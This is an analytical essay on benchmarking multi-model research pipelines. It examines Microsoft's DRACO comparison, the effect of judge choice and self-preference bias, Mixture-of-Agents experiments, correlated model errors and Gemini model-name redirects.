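Microsoft does not explain what the standard error covers. Zhong and colleagues report averages rather than a score for each task, so 1.90 may be the standard error of Critique's average alone. If Perplexity's average has the same standard error, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 1.90, or 2.7, and the interval widens to between 1.7 and 12.3, which would still put Critique ahead.

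The "five independent runs" for each question probably don't measure the variation between reports. In the DRACO paper, the judge graded the same reports five times, and Microsoft says it followed the same protocol. Repeated grading measures how consistent the judge is. To measure how much the score would change if Researcher wrote its reports again, Microsoft would have had to generate several reports for each question.

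More seriously, Microsoft took the rival scores from the paper and did not rerun those systems. Critique and Perplexity's product differ in their models, harnesses, search tools and test dates, and any of these could account for Microsoft's 7.0-point lead. One change of harness or one model upgrade can have about as large an effect. Zhong and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 with ordinary search and code tools, and with GPT-5.2 as judge it scored 42.7, which is 7.7 points less than Perplexity's system, which uses the same model in a different harness. Replacing Claude Opus 4.5 with 4.6 inside Perplexity's system added 7.1 points.

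Perplexity may have slightly handicapped its own product when it built the benchmark. The requests came from its dissatisfied users. The experts also had to revise a rubric whenever Perplexity Deep Research scored above 90 percent on it, which happened for about 45 percent of the tasks. Critique was not subject to such a filter. Microsoft also ran its test after the tasks and rubrics were online, and its announcement does not mention blocking them from Researcher's web searches.

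The lead is good evidence that Critique was competitive with the best research products of early 2026, at least with GPT-5.2 as the grader, but it provides very little evidence of why.

### The comparison with single-model Researcher

Microsoft's other comparison holds much more constant. Both versions of Researcher presumably had the same search tools, and GPT-5.2 graded both. gauravanand reports that Critique did better than the single-model version on all four DRACO dimensions, with p < 0.0001 for each. The gains were 3.33 for breadth and depth, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy. The announcement's text gives no figure for citations and no overall score for the single-model version.

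The units of these gains are also unclear. Cloud Wars gives the improvements in breadth and presentation as 32 and 46 percent. If a gain of 3.04 is 46 percent, the single-model version scored only 6.6 for presentation. On DRACO's 0-to-100 scale, with Gemini-3-Pro as judge, the weakest system in the paper scored 58.1. Even a much stricter judge would hardly explain so large a difference, so Microsoft probably used another scale, and readers can't compare these gains with the 7.0-point lead.

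The p-values come from paired tests. They are strong evidence of a real gain if Microsoft counted each task as one observation, but they are too small if it counted five gradings of each task as five observations.

Critique's gain was significant in eight of the ten domains. The exceptions were academic questions (p = 0.27) and "needle in a haystack" tasks (p = 0.16), such as the one about the treehouses. Microsoft attributes both to high variance. With an average of ten tasks per domain, a test can easily miss a modest gain, so these results don't show that the review is useless there. The gain on needle tasks could plausibly be smaller, though, because Microsoft says the reviewer mainly makes better use of existing sources and does not add many new ones. If the first model never found the designer's name, editing the draft would not supply it.

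The reviewer is also instructed to check for completeness, reliable sources and precise citations, all of which earn points under DRACO's rubrics. This overlap is reasonable if customers want the same things, but it means the score partly measures how well the reviewer's checklist matches the judge's.

### A second pass or a second provider

Critique adds a second pass to single-model Researcher and gives that pass to another provider's model. The announcement includes no test in which GPT reviews its own draft with the same instructions, so the gain could come from either change. Microsoft also does not state which model the single-model version used. If it was GPT, Claude alone might have matched Critique simply by being better at writing reports.

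| Draft | Review | Did Microsoft report it? | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, not named | None | Yes | The starting point |
| GPT | GPT | No | The benefit of a second pass |
| GPT | Claude | Yes | The second pass and second provider together |
| Claude | None | No | Whether Claude alone is better |
| Claude | Claude | No | Whether Claude needs GPT's draft |

The gateway company OpenRouter did include a model combined with itself in its DRACO tests. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 58.8 percent alone, 65.5 percent when combined with itself and 67.6 percent when combined with GPT-5.5, according to Data Science Dojo. Most of the gain in that system was therefore possible without a second provider. That share may be different for Microsoft, because OpenRouter merges several finished answers, whereas Critique revises one draft.

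### How scores change with the judge

The judge is one more model in the pipeline that produces a benchmark score. Zhong and colleagues had three models grade the same systems:

| System | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (Opus 4.6) | 70.5 | 50.4 | 75.5 |
| Perplexity (Opus 4.5) | 67.2 | 43.3 | 70.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.8 | 42.7 | 70.1 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 59.0 | 37.8 | 61.4 |
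| OpenAI (o3) | 52.1 | 31.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.7 | 31.9 | 58.7 |
| OpenAI (o4-mini) | 41.9 | 25.3 | 41.7 |

The top system's score ranges from 50.4 to 75.5, depending on the judge. Zhong and colleagues call the ranking stable. The first four places are the same with every judge, but the fifth and sixth are not. OpenAI's o3 system leads Claude Opus 4.5 by 5.4 points with Gemini as judge, but trails it by 0.2 with GPT-5.2 and by 9.3 with Claude Sonnet.

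Even when the ranking stays the same, the gaps between systems change with the judge. Perplexity's system on Opus 4.5 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 7.4 points with Gemini as judge, but by only 0.2 with Claude Sonnet. The first result suggests that Perplexity's harness more than makes up for an older model, and the second that the two systems are equal. Microsoft's lead of 7.0 points might have been 2 or 12 with another judge. Microsoft reported results from only one judge, which it described as the strictest of the three.

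A judge's settings matter as well as the choice of model. In the DRACO paper, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet graded with reasoning switched off, and Gemini graded with reasoning set to low. The paper does not test whether GPT-5.2 would grade less strictly if it reasoned before each verdict.

### The case for model judges

A full grading of DRACO takes 3,934 verdicts for each system, and five gradings take almost 20,000. Few organisations could pay experts to do that for every new product. The rubric also leaves the judge less discretion than a request for an overall mark would. The judge answers narrow questions, such as whether a report names the right architect, and experts decided in advance how much each answer should count. In the DRACO paper, regrading the same reports changed the averages by only a few tenths of a point.

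Other benchmarks support the claim that rankings are fairly stable. *DREAM* (2026) found that absolute scores changed only slightly between judges and the ranking of the research agents stayed the same. Model judges also agree quite well with people. In *CompareDR* (2026), an automated evaluator chose the same report as human readers in 69 of 80 comparisons (86 percent). With so few comparisons, the true rate could be from about 77 to 92 percent.

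People often disagree about reports, too. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared three models as possible judges with human graders on 200 reports. Overall agreement with the humans was 71.8 percent for GPT-5.5, 70.6 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 70.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. The humans agreed with each other 68.8 percent of the time.

A model judge is therefore a sensible way to find large differences between systems that the same judge has graded. High average agreement with people is less reassuring when two systems are close, because a judge can agree with people on most reports and still score one provider's reports too high.

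### Do judges favour their own family?

In the table, Claude Sonnet's scores are higher than Gemini's by 10.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 12.0 points for Claude Opus 4.5. They are 3 to 5 points higher for Perplexity's two systems, which run on Claude models inside Perplexity's harness, and slightly lower for the two OpenAI systems. One would expect this pattern if Sonnet favored reports from its own model family, but it could also arise if Gemini scores Claude's reports too low and Sonnet grades them correctly. As *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out, a model may rate its own answers highly because they are good, so a test for bias needs an outside standard of quality.

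Studies with such a standard do find bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied the same kind of yes-or-no grading that DRACO uses. On some of their benchmarks, a program could check every criterion, so they knew when the judge was wrong. When an output failed a criterion, some judges were over 50 percent more likely to pass it if they had written it. Fixed rubrics therefore do not prevent this bias. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective rubrics, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points, which is more than Critique's lead. Using several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

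*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how each judge ranked its own medical answers with how other judges ranked the same answers. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the others did, even when authorship was hidden. This was true even of Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than one percent of judgments.

The evidence about whole model families is more mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges tended to give higher scores to other models from their own families after controlling for quality, and that Llama 3 8B marked its own outputs down. In the medical study, the family result included the judge's own answers, so it can't show whether a judge also favours other models in its family.

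The judge in Microsoft's test, GPT-5.2, came from the same provider as the drafting model, while the main rival, Perplexity, ran on Claude. A bias toward GPT's writing could have increased Critique's lead over Perplexity. The same bias might have worked against Critique in the comparison with single-model Researcher. If the single model was GPT, the judge was comparing a report written entirely by GPT with one that Claude had revised, and it still rated the revised one higher.

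The DRACO table gives little reason to suspect GPT-5.2 in particular of favoring OpenAI's systems. GPT-5.2 scored OpenAI's o3 system 20.4 points lower than Gemini did, about the same gap as for the leading Perplexity system and a larger one than for Claude Opus 4.5. A second judge from a provider outside the pipeline, such as Google, would have been a better check than this indirect evidence.

### When the judge retires

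By May 2026, Gemini-3-Pro, the main judge in the DRACO paper, was no longer available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that Claude Opus 4.6 replaced it as judge. With this judge, Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent, almost ten points above the best score in the DRACO paper, but Anthropic warns that the two scores are not directly comparable. The judge and the model under test were also both Claude models, as they were when Sonnet graded Claude models generously.

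OpenRouter chose a different replacement judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion* (Thomas, 2026) gives the same warning about comparing its scores with the paper's. Opus 4.8's score of 58.8 percent comes from OpenRouter's tests. Steel.dev, which lists DRACO results from several companies, presents the 21.6-point gap between the two Opus 4.8 scores as an example of the judge's influence. The judge is probably responsible for much of the gap, but Anthropic also ran the model at maximum effort and gave it code execution, which OpenRouter's harness lacked in May. Measuring how much each cause contributed would require grading one set of reports with both judges.

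DeepResearch Bench handled the same problem more carefully. Google had announced that it would retire the benchmark's judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in June 2026. The benchmark's maintainers tested the three candidates against human graders, chose GPT-5.5, and put the scores it assigned on a separate leaderboard. They said they would regrade the systems from their original paper and asked other teams to resubmit their results. Because the judge needs only the finished reports, a team that has saved them can get a new score even for a system that no longer runs.

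## Does mixing help? Mixture-of-Agents and its single-model control

Microsoft reported no test in which GPT reviewed its own draft, so it's unclear how much of the benefit in its Critique result came from a second provider and how much from a second pass. Researchers have run this kind of control on Mixture-of-Agents (MoA), a 2024 method that merges several models' answers. They found that one good model, sampled several times, usually did as well as a mixture or better. Experiments on newer models have mostly given the same result. A second provider's model can help when it is about as accurate as the first and makes different mistakes, or when each model is better at a different role.

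### How Mixture-of-Agents works

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, divide the work between proposers, which write answers, and an aggregator, which combines them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Each proposer in the first layer answers the user's question independently.
2. The program puts the question and all the answers into a new prompt, which asks for a single better answer and warns that some of the material may be biased or wrong.
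3. Every model in the next layer responds to that prompt.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 for each further layer. The last layer contains only the aggregator, whose response goes to the user.

The standard version used six open-weight models in three layers, with Alibaba's Qwen1.5-110B-Chat as the aggregator. It makes 13 calls per question.

The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 realistic instructions. A GPT-4 judge compares each response with a reference response from GPT-4, and the score is how often it picks the new response, corrected for length. MoA scored 65.1 percent, compared with 57.5 percent for GPT-4o and 51.3 percent for WizardLM, the strongest of the six members.

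Those comparisons set 13 calls against one. Wang and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which both versions had two layers and six proposed answers. Six different models scored 61.3 percent and one model sampled six times scored 56.7 percent, so they concluded that diversity helps. They did not name the single model, but its score matches that of Qwen1.5-110B-Chat in another of their tables, where WizardLM scored 63.8 percent as a proposer. If WizardLM's figure also came from six samples, one well-chosen proposer scored higher than the six-model mixture.

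### The single-model control

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*. Their method, Self-MoA, takes several samples from the best individual model and gives them to the aggregator. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the mixture and Self-MoA each gave six proposed answers to the same Qwen aggregator. Li and colleagues then tested 13 mixtures of three small models with different specialities on MMLU (general knowledge), CRUX (predicting the inputs and outputs of short programs) and MATH (competition problems).

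| Benchmark | Best model, one answer | Best mixture | Self-MoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 53.1 | 59.1 | 65.7 |
| MMLU | 66.2 | 68.9 | 69.0 |
| CRUX | 49.5 | 47.0 | 50.8 |
| MATH | 69.6 | 67.6 | 68.4 |

Self-MoA beat every mixture, though by only 0.1 points on MMLU. On CRUX and MATH, every mixture did worse than a single answer from the best model. Self-MoA also did worse than a single answer on MATH, probably because the general-purpose aggregator was weaker at mathematics than the model whose answers it combined. When the mathematics model both generated and combined the answers, the score rose to 69.8.

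To explain these results, Li and colleagues measured the average accuracy and diversity of about 70 sets of proposers. A one-standard-deviation increase in average accuracy went with a gain of 2.6 to 4.7 points, depending on the benchmark, and the same increase in diversity went with a gain of 1.4 to 2.8 points. Adding a different model often raises diversity but lowers average accuracy, and the effect of the lower accuracy can easily outweigh the benefit of the added diversity.

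Self-MoA had an advantage that a real product might lack, because Li and colleagues knew which model was best at each task. When they pooled the three benchmarks and used the model with the best overall average for all of them, Self-MoA scored 59.7 percent and the best mixture scored 60.0 percent.

The name "Self-MoA" is also slightly misleading. On AlpacaEval, WizardLM wrote the answers and Qwen combined them, so the system still used models from two developers. In an MMLU test, six answers from Llama 3.1 8B, combined by Qwen2-7B, scored 71.3 percent. An all-Qwen version scored 69.0 percent, although the two models were equally good alone. A version with three answers from each model scored 70.7 percent. These results are good evidence against mixing the models that propose answers, but not against using one model to propose answers and another to combine them.

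*When Agents Disagree* (2026) attributes the conflict between the two MoA papers to the aggregator, and argues that diversity helps only if the aggregator is good enough at selecting answers. It criticises both papers for never varying the aggregation method. But Wang and colleagues had tried an aggregator that picked one answer, and it did worse than one that merged the answers.

### Votes and shared errors

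A majority vote is simpler than a merged answer, and its accuracy is easy to calculate. Suppose that three models each answer 80 percent of questions correctly, and that the vote is right when at least two of them are. If their errors are independent, the vote's accuracy is:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The vote is therefore right 89.6 percent of the time. If the models always fail together, it is right 80 percent of the time, the same as one model. If exactly two models fail whenever any model fails, and each pair does so equally often, the vote is right only 70 percent of the time, which is worse than one model.

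Unequal accuracy can also make a majority vote worse than the best model alone. If three models are right 90, 70 and 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the vote is right 86.8 percent of the time.

Real models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions from the Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. After adjusting for features such as accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on errors only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than other pairs. More accurate models agreed on errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

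Newer results are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often models fail on the same questions, whether or not they give the same wrong answer, across 15 models including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A correlation of 0 means that failures are unrelated, and 1 means that they always coincide. On a mix of easier benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.53 for models from the same provider and 0.46 for models from different providers. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

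To estimate roughly how these correlations affect the vote, suppose that the three 80-percent models succeed or fail together on 46 percent of questions and are independent on the rest, which produces a correlation of 0.46. The vote is then right 0.46 × 80 + 0.54 × 89.6 = 85.2 percent of the time. With the same-provider correlation of 0.53, it is right 84.5 percent of the time. Three different models from one provider would therefore give most of the benefit, and spreading them over three providers would add only 0.7 points. Chen measured a correlation of 0.80 between repeated samples from one model, which would give 81.9 percent.

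Panels of judge models have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. A standard formula converts the correlation of their errors into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

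With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same average correlation can't raise that number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The panel scored 72.0 percent and its best member 71.8. On another dataset, the panel scored 77.7 percent and its best member 84.2.

### Tests on newer models

Chen also tested all 455 possible groups of three from the same 15 models. On average, the majority vote scored 10 points below the group's best member on MMLU-Pro and 2 points below on the easier mix. Mixing helped when the models were about equally good. Among six models with accuracies from 74 to 86.5 percent, combining three answers from different models beat combining three samples from the best one by an average of 2.7 points. The advantage varied from 1.0 to 5.0 points, depending on how Chen divided the samples. On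 MATH-500, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

In *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems*, Marjanović, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that adding models to a pool nearly always lowered the score relative to the pool's best model using the same method. They collected five answers per question from each of 23 open-weight models on three science benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam. They then combined models by majority vote, by having a judge model pick an answer, or by having a router choose one model in advance. In the vote and judge tests, larger pools also had more answers to draw on, so a shortage of samples can't explain the loss.

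Repeated sampling of one model did help. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best model scored 29.4 percent with one answer, 32.2 percent with a vote over five answers and 36.5 percent when a judge picked one of five. The pools that beat their best member on that exam came from a single model family, mainly Google's Gemma 4. On another benchmark, a judge choosing among the most accurate models gained about 2 points. The models had no tools and did not see one another's work, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit from the second model in a more elaborate workflow such as Zoom's.

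A mixture can also make a system more cautious. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared diverse groups of models with equally capable but less diverse ones. When the groups voted, the diverse ones gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks and more correct answers on all but one, Humanity's Last Exam. On that benchmark, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions but also 1.2 fewer correct ones, because they left 5.5 more unanswered. A user who can send unanswered questions to an expert might prefer the diverse group, but it would rank lower on a benchmark that counts only correct answers.

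No vote or router can succeed on a question that every member gets wrong. Chen found that all 67 models in a larger pool failed on 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems, or 5.2 percent. In a set of 79 graduate-level science questions, the number that every model got wrong was ten when the models had to write their own answers and zero when the questions were multiple-choice. An MoA aggregator could in principle answer a question correctly even when every member gets it wrong, because it writes a new answer.

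When one member is right, the pipeline still has to identify which one. Chen asked GPT-5 mini to choose the best model for each question from a description of the models' strengths. It chose the strongest overall model every time, so the router did no better than using that model alone.

### Specialists and checkers

Mixing has produced its largest gains where models do different jobs. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, tested all 16 ways to assign GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5.1 to two roles, a planner and an executor that carries out the plan with tools. They compared each mixed team with a blend of the two single-model teams built from its models, which split the tasks so that their average cost matched the mixed team's as closely as possible.

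On SWE-bench Lite, a set of programming tasks, GPT-5.4 as planner with MiniMax as executor beat its blend by 44 points. With the roles reversed, the pair scored 8.1 points below its blend. Claude as planner with GLM as executor scored 36 points below its blend. On a finance benchmark where the four models were about equally good, mixing made almost no difference. The 44-point gain may overstate the practical benefit, because a blend can score well below the better of the two single-model teams.

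The savings are easier to explain. The executor reads long tool outputs and typically costs six times as much as the planner, so using a cheap but competent executor lowers the total cost considerably. Across the five benchmarks, mixed teams matched the best single-model team at 1.4 to 12 times lower cost.

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested all 27 ways of assigning three models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to the roles of planner, executor and verifier. The best mixed team used the Google model as planner and the Anthropic model in the other two roles. It passed 26.7 percent of its runs for $20.52, while the all-Anthropic team passed 22.7 percent for $39.58. Each team ran 25 tasks three times, so the mixed team passed 20 of 75 runs and the all-Anthropic team passed 17. That difference is weak evidence of higher accuracy, especially since the ranking of the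 27 teams changed greatly between runs, but the evidence of lower cost is stronger.

The same study shows how a weak verifier can lower a team's score. The verifiers had approved 49 percent of the work that a separate grading program rejected. The rate was 36 percent for GPT-5.4 Mini and 77 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. When Gemini 3 Flash filled every role, removing the verifier raised the average partial score by 5.5 points.

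*Verification Mirage* (2026) gives a good reason to choose a checker from another provider. It had six models check one another's wrong answers to medical questions about images, without revealing which model had written each one, and reports that models accept their own errors more readily than other models' errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites some further evidence from software, a study by Ron and colleagues in which voting over three versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites Nogueira and colleagues, who found that combining models gave less than half the reliability gain that independent errors would have produced.

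A checker that uses the same model as the writer can still be useful. It can compare several drafts, concentrate on one claim at a time and look up evidence that the drafts missed (*VeriHarness*, 2026). *RubricRefine* (2026) tested the provider's effect by changing only the checker. When GPT-4.1 wrote tool-using programs, the success rate was 86.1 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the checker and 85.2 percent with GPT-4.1 checking its own work. The difference was well within the variation between runs, and the mixed version had only three runs, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

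### How to attribute a gain to mixing

A convincing experiment would run the mixed pipeline and every single-model version of it, with the same harness and comparable budgets. Budgets matter because a multi-model system usually makes more calls. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies and found 123 cases in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could also produce several answers.

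One of those nine studies tested 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A single answer was right 67.0 percent of the time, a debate among five copies of the model 71.5 percent, and a simple vote over the five answers from the debate's opening round 74.7 percent. The vote required fewer model calls than the full debate.

Budgets often can't be matched exactly, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a rule for unequal ones. An experimenter can credit a gain to communication between models only if the comparison system used at least as many resources, and can rule out a gain only if that system used no more. The experimenter should choose which resources to match, such as tokens, money or tool calls, before seeing the results. In a mixed pipeline, equal numbers of tokens may cost very different amounts.

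Counting calls alone underestimates the cost of a debate, because the models also read one another's answers. For K models and T rounds, where each model reads only the others' latest answers, the cost in ordinary single answers is:

K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

Here r is the share of tokens in an ordinary call that the model writes. If r is one half, a two-round debate among three models uses as many tokens as nine single answers, so a fair control would give one model nine attempts.

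Roles call for a further precaution. Many developers replace one model at a time and keep each change that helps. The following invented scores show how this can fail:

| | A executes | B executes |
|---|---|---|
| A plans | 60 | 70 |
| B plans | 66 | 58 |

Starting with A in both roles, the developer gains 10 points by making B the executor, or 6 by making B the planner. If the two gains added up, B would score 76 in both roles, but it scores 58. The 18-point shortfall is an interaction, meaning the effect of changing one role depends on which model has the other. The best team here is mixed, but the developer needs the full table to see that its 10-point advantage over the better single-model team depends on the pairing.

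Averages can hide the same thing. Jiang and colleagues use a Shapley value, which in a two-role team is the effect of upgrading one role, averaged over the cases where the other role has the old model and the new one. In the table, the average effect of replacing A with B is +1 for the executor and −3 for the planner. A developer who saw only these averages might conclude that the choice of model hardly matters.

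Testing every assignment of two models to three roles requires eight versions of a pipeline, and three models require 27. *EO-Agents* (2026) ran all eight for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same prompts and other settings, in a pipeline that filters research ideas, develops them into hypotheses and judges the results. Because the judge's model also varied, the design can also show whether a judge favours hypotheses from its own model. Such careful comparisons are uncommon. In their review, Mai and colleagues found that studies of multi-agent systems were the least likely to isolate the effect of assigning work to particular models or agents. They rated 48 percent of the comparisons they assessed in this area as having a high risk of bias.

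Because scores are noisy, the highest score among 27 combinations is probably partly luck. Experimenters should choose the best mixed team and the best single-model team on one set of tasks, then compare the two on another set, with enough repeated runs to measure the difference.

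## Model names that change meaning: Gemini endpoints and configuration placeholders

An experiment that compares a mixed pipeline with its single-model versions works only if each model name refers to the same model throughout. Google has often broken this condition with Gemini by redirecting dated names to newer models, moving its "latest" aliases to different models and reusing a retired model's name for its successor. A user's own configuration can also change which model a name refers to. Researchers have also measured changes in hosted models whose names stayed the same.

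### A dated name that moved

On 6 May 2025, Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06`. Kilpatrick (2025), a product manager at Google, announced in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* that the previous preview's name, which ended in `03-25` for 25 March, now pointed to the new version, "so no action is required to use the improved model". Kilpatrick cited better coding and fewer function-calling errors at the same price. The notice about the old name came near the end of the announcement and was easy to miss. Willison (2025), in *6th May 2025*, describes rushing out a software update to support the new name, then learning that the old one already led to the same model.

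Many developers had assumed that a model name containing a date identified a snapshot. Google's documentation supported that assumption. A copy hosted by Apidog uses `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` to show how to specify a preview version. The same passage warns that preview models may not be suitable for production use.

In the forum thread *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, one developer posted the service's response to a request for the March model. The response's version field listed the May model. The request contained 8,920 tokens out of a total of 17,112, so the model had generated 8,192 tokens, which was the output limit. The developer suspected that hidden reasoning had used up the limit. Another developer reported that requests which used to take 20 seconds now took more than five minutes. These reports show that the redirect could break a working application. They don't show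 that the new version was worse overall, because people with complaints are the most likely to post in such a thread. The new version also ranked first on WebDev Arena, where people compare web apps that models have built.

It also affected at least one public benchmark. According to the thread, the team behind the Aider coding benchmark found a mistake in the cost it had published for the March model, but could not correct the figure with a new run because the name now led to a different model.

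One participant defended Google, saying that preview models are experimental and users had been warned. The thread's author accepted that previews can change but argued that Google's terms did not mention dated names. The author also said that public benchmarks rely heavily on previews because the newest models are often available only in that form. Google's terms probably did permit the change, but an error message would have served benchmark users better than a redirect, because they would have known that the March model was gone. Another developer in the thread would have preferred an error to hours of debugging.

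Kilpatrick wrote only "03-25", but two model names ended in those digits, a paid `preview` version and a free `exp` (experimental) one. In *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), a user reported on 7 May that the free endpoint still returned the March version, though the user thought it had briefly been redirected after the release. A reply explained that only the paid name had been redirected. Two researchers who both reported testing "Gemini 2.5 Pro (03-25)" that day could therefore have tested different models.

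The May name also stopped referring to its original model. In *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a paying customer asked why output from the May version had started to resemble that of the final release, `gemini-2.5-pro`. The reply confirmed that the name now led to that model.

### The "latest" alias and the end of Gemini 3 Pro

Google launched Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 18 November 2025. The alias `gemini-pro-latest` switched to this model on 21 January 2026, according to Google's release notes (Google, 2026). The model's successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, came out on 19 February. A week later, Google announced that it would shut down the older model on 9 March, 111 days after its launch. *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* gives 6 March as the date the "latest" alias would move to the new model. The only reason Google gave was that it was continuing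 to improve its models.

A user replied that under its terms Google had to give at least two weeks' notice before shutting down a preview model, but had given only eleven days when it announced the shutdown on 26 February. The user asked for a delay until 12 March, but Google kept to its date. Other users objected to the replacement itself. One had received only "unavailable" errors from 3.1 Pro for days. Another had been using 3 Pro to start a scene in a story and 3.1 Pro to develop it, and lost half of that workflow.

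Google gave conflicting accounts of what would happen to the old name. A reply in the same thread said that code using `gemini-3-pro-preview` would return an error after 9 March. That matched Google's *Gemini deprecations*, which in December 2025 defined a shutdown as the point when the endpoint is no longer available. But in its release notes for 9 March, which are better evidence because they were written when the change happened, Google wrote that the name "now points to" Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Zoom's record pipeline depended on the retired model, so a request under the original name would now reach a different model, if it worked at all.

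Google has since done the same to models it had released as stable. The table combines Google's announcements with Google release notes republished in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

| Name in the request | Model that answers | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` | `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06` | 6 May 2025 |
| `gemini-3-pro-preview` | `gemini-3.1-pro-preview` | 9 March 2026 |
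| `gemini-3.5-flash` | `gemini-3.6-flash` | 8 October 2026 |
| `gemini-3.7-flash` | `gemini-3.8-flash` | 8 October 2026 |
| `gemini-2.5-pro` | `gemini-3.8-flash` | 1 December 2026 |
| `gemini-2.5-flash` | `gemini-3.5-flash-lite` | 1 December 2026 |
| `gemini-4-argon` | `gemini-4-carbon` | 15 December 2026 |

Requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash went to that model for only eight weeks. Requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro now go to a model from Google's faster, cheaper Flash line. For Gemini 4 Argon, Google warns that the replacement can use more reasoning tokens, which may raise costs and slow responses. A benchmark's reported cost per task could therefore change even if accuracy did not.

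### The same code on three dates

Suppose a researcher is improving the planner's prompt in a mixed pipeline. The scores below are invented, but the models are the ones Google's announcements imply, assuming the alias moved on schedule.

| Date | Name in the configuration | Model that answers | Prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March | `gemini-pro-latest` | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Old | 60 |
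| 7 March | `gemini-pro-latest` | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | New | 66 |
| 10 March | `gemini-3-pro-preview` | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Old | 65 |

On 7 March the researcher sees a gain of six points and credits the new prompt, but five of those points came from a change of model. On 10 March the researcher learns about the alias and repeats the baseline with the older model's exact name. The request still goes to the new model, and the score is 65. The researcher now has baselines of 60 and 65 that appear to come from one model, and may attribute the difference to run-to-run variation. If the old name had returned an error, the researcher would at least have known that the repeat was impossible.

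Both models were available under their exact names from 19 February to 9 March, so the researcher could have tested each prompt with each model then and separated the two effects. After that, the response could still have shown the redirect, as it did in 2025, when its version field contained the name of the model that had answered. Logs should therefore include both the requested and returned model names.

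### From placeholder to answering model

A provider's alias is only one of several places where a name can change. In the invented pipeline from the first section, the published code might not name a planner at all, only a placeholder called `PLANNER_MODEL`. The program and the services behind it then turn that placeholder into a model in several steps:

1. **Variable.** The code looks up the value of `PLANNER_MODEL`.
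2. **Environment setting.** The developer's machine supplies the value `smart`.
3. **Framework default.** If a colleague's machine has no such setting, the software framework supplies its own default, which can change when someone updates the framework.
4. **Gateway alias.** The gateway's configuration translates `smart` into `gemini-pro-latest`.
5. **Provider alias.** Google translates `gemini-pro-latest` into the name of a particular model, such as `gemini-3.1-pro-preview`.
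6. **Snapshot.** That name selects a fixed set of weights, unless the provider has redirected it.
7. **Serving build.** The provider runs the weights with a particular combination of software, hardware, filters and hidden instructions.

The published code shows only the first step. The owner can record the second, third and fourth, and the response may reveal the fifth or sixth. Outsiders usually can't observe the seventh.

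Gateways can add their own redirects or change the billing. NekroAgent's *Model Deprecations & Discontinuations & Redirections* (2026), which covers a gateway for an agent framework, warns that after a model is discontinued, the service may bill users at the new version's rate without telling them. Users can also easily lose track of their own model changes. In Google's thread about Gemini 3 Pro, one user who normally called 2.5 Flash had switched to 3.0 when errors occurred, and asked how to find out which calls had used which model.

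For an open-weight model, the host also matters. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) therefore defines a hosted service by its model, provider, settings and time of measurement.

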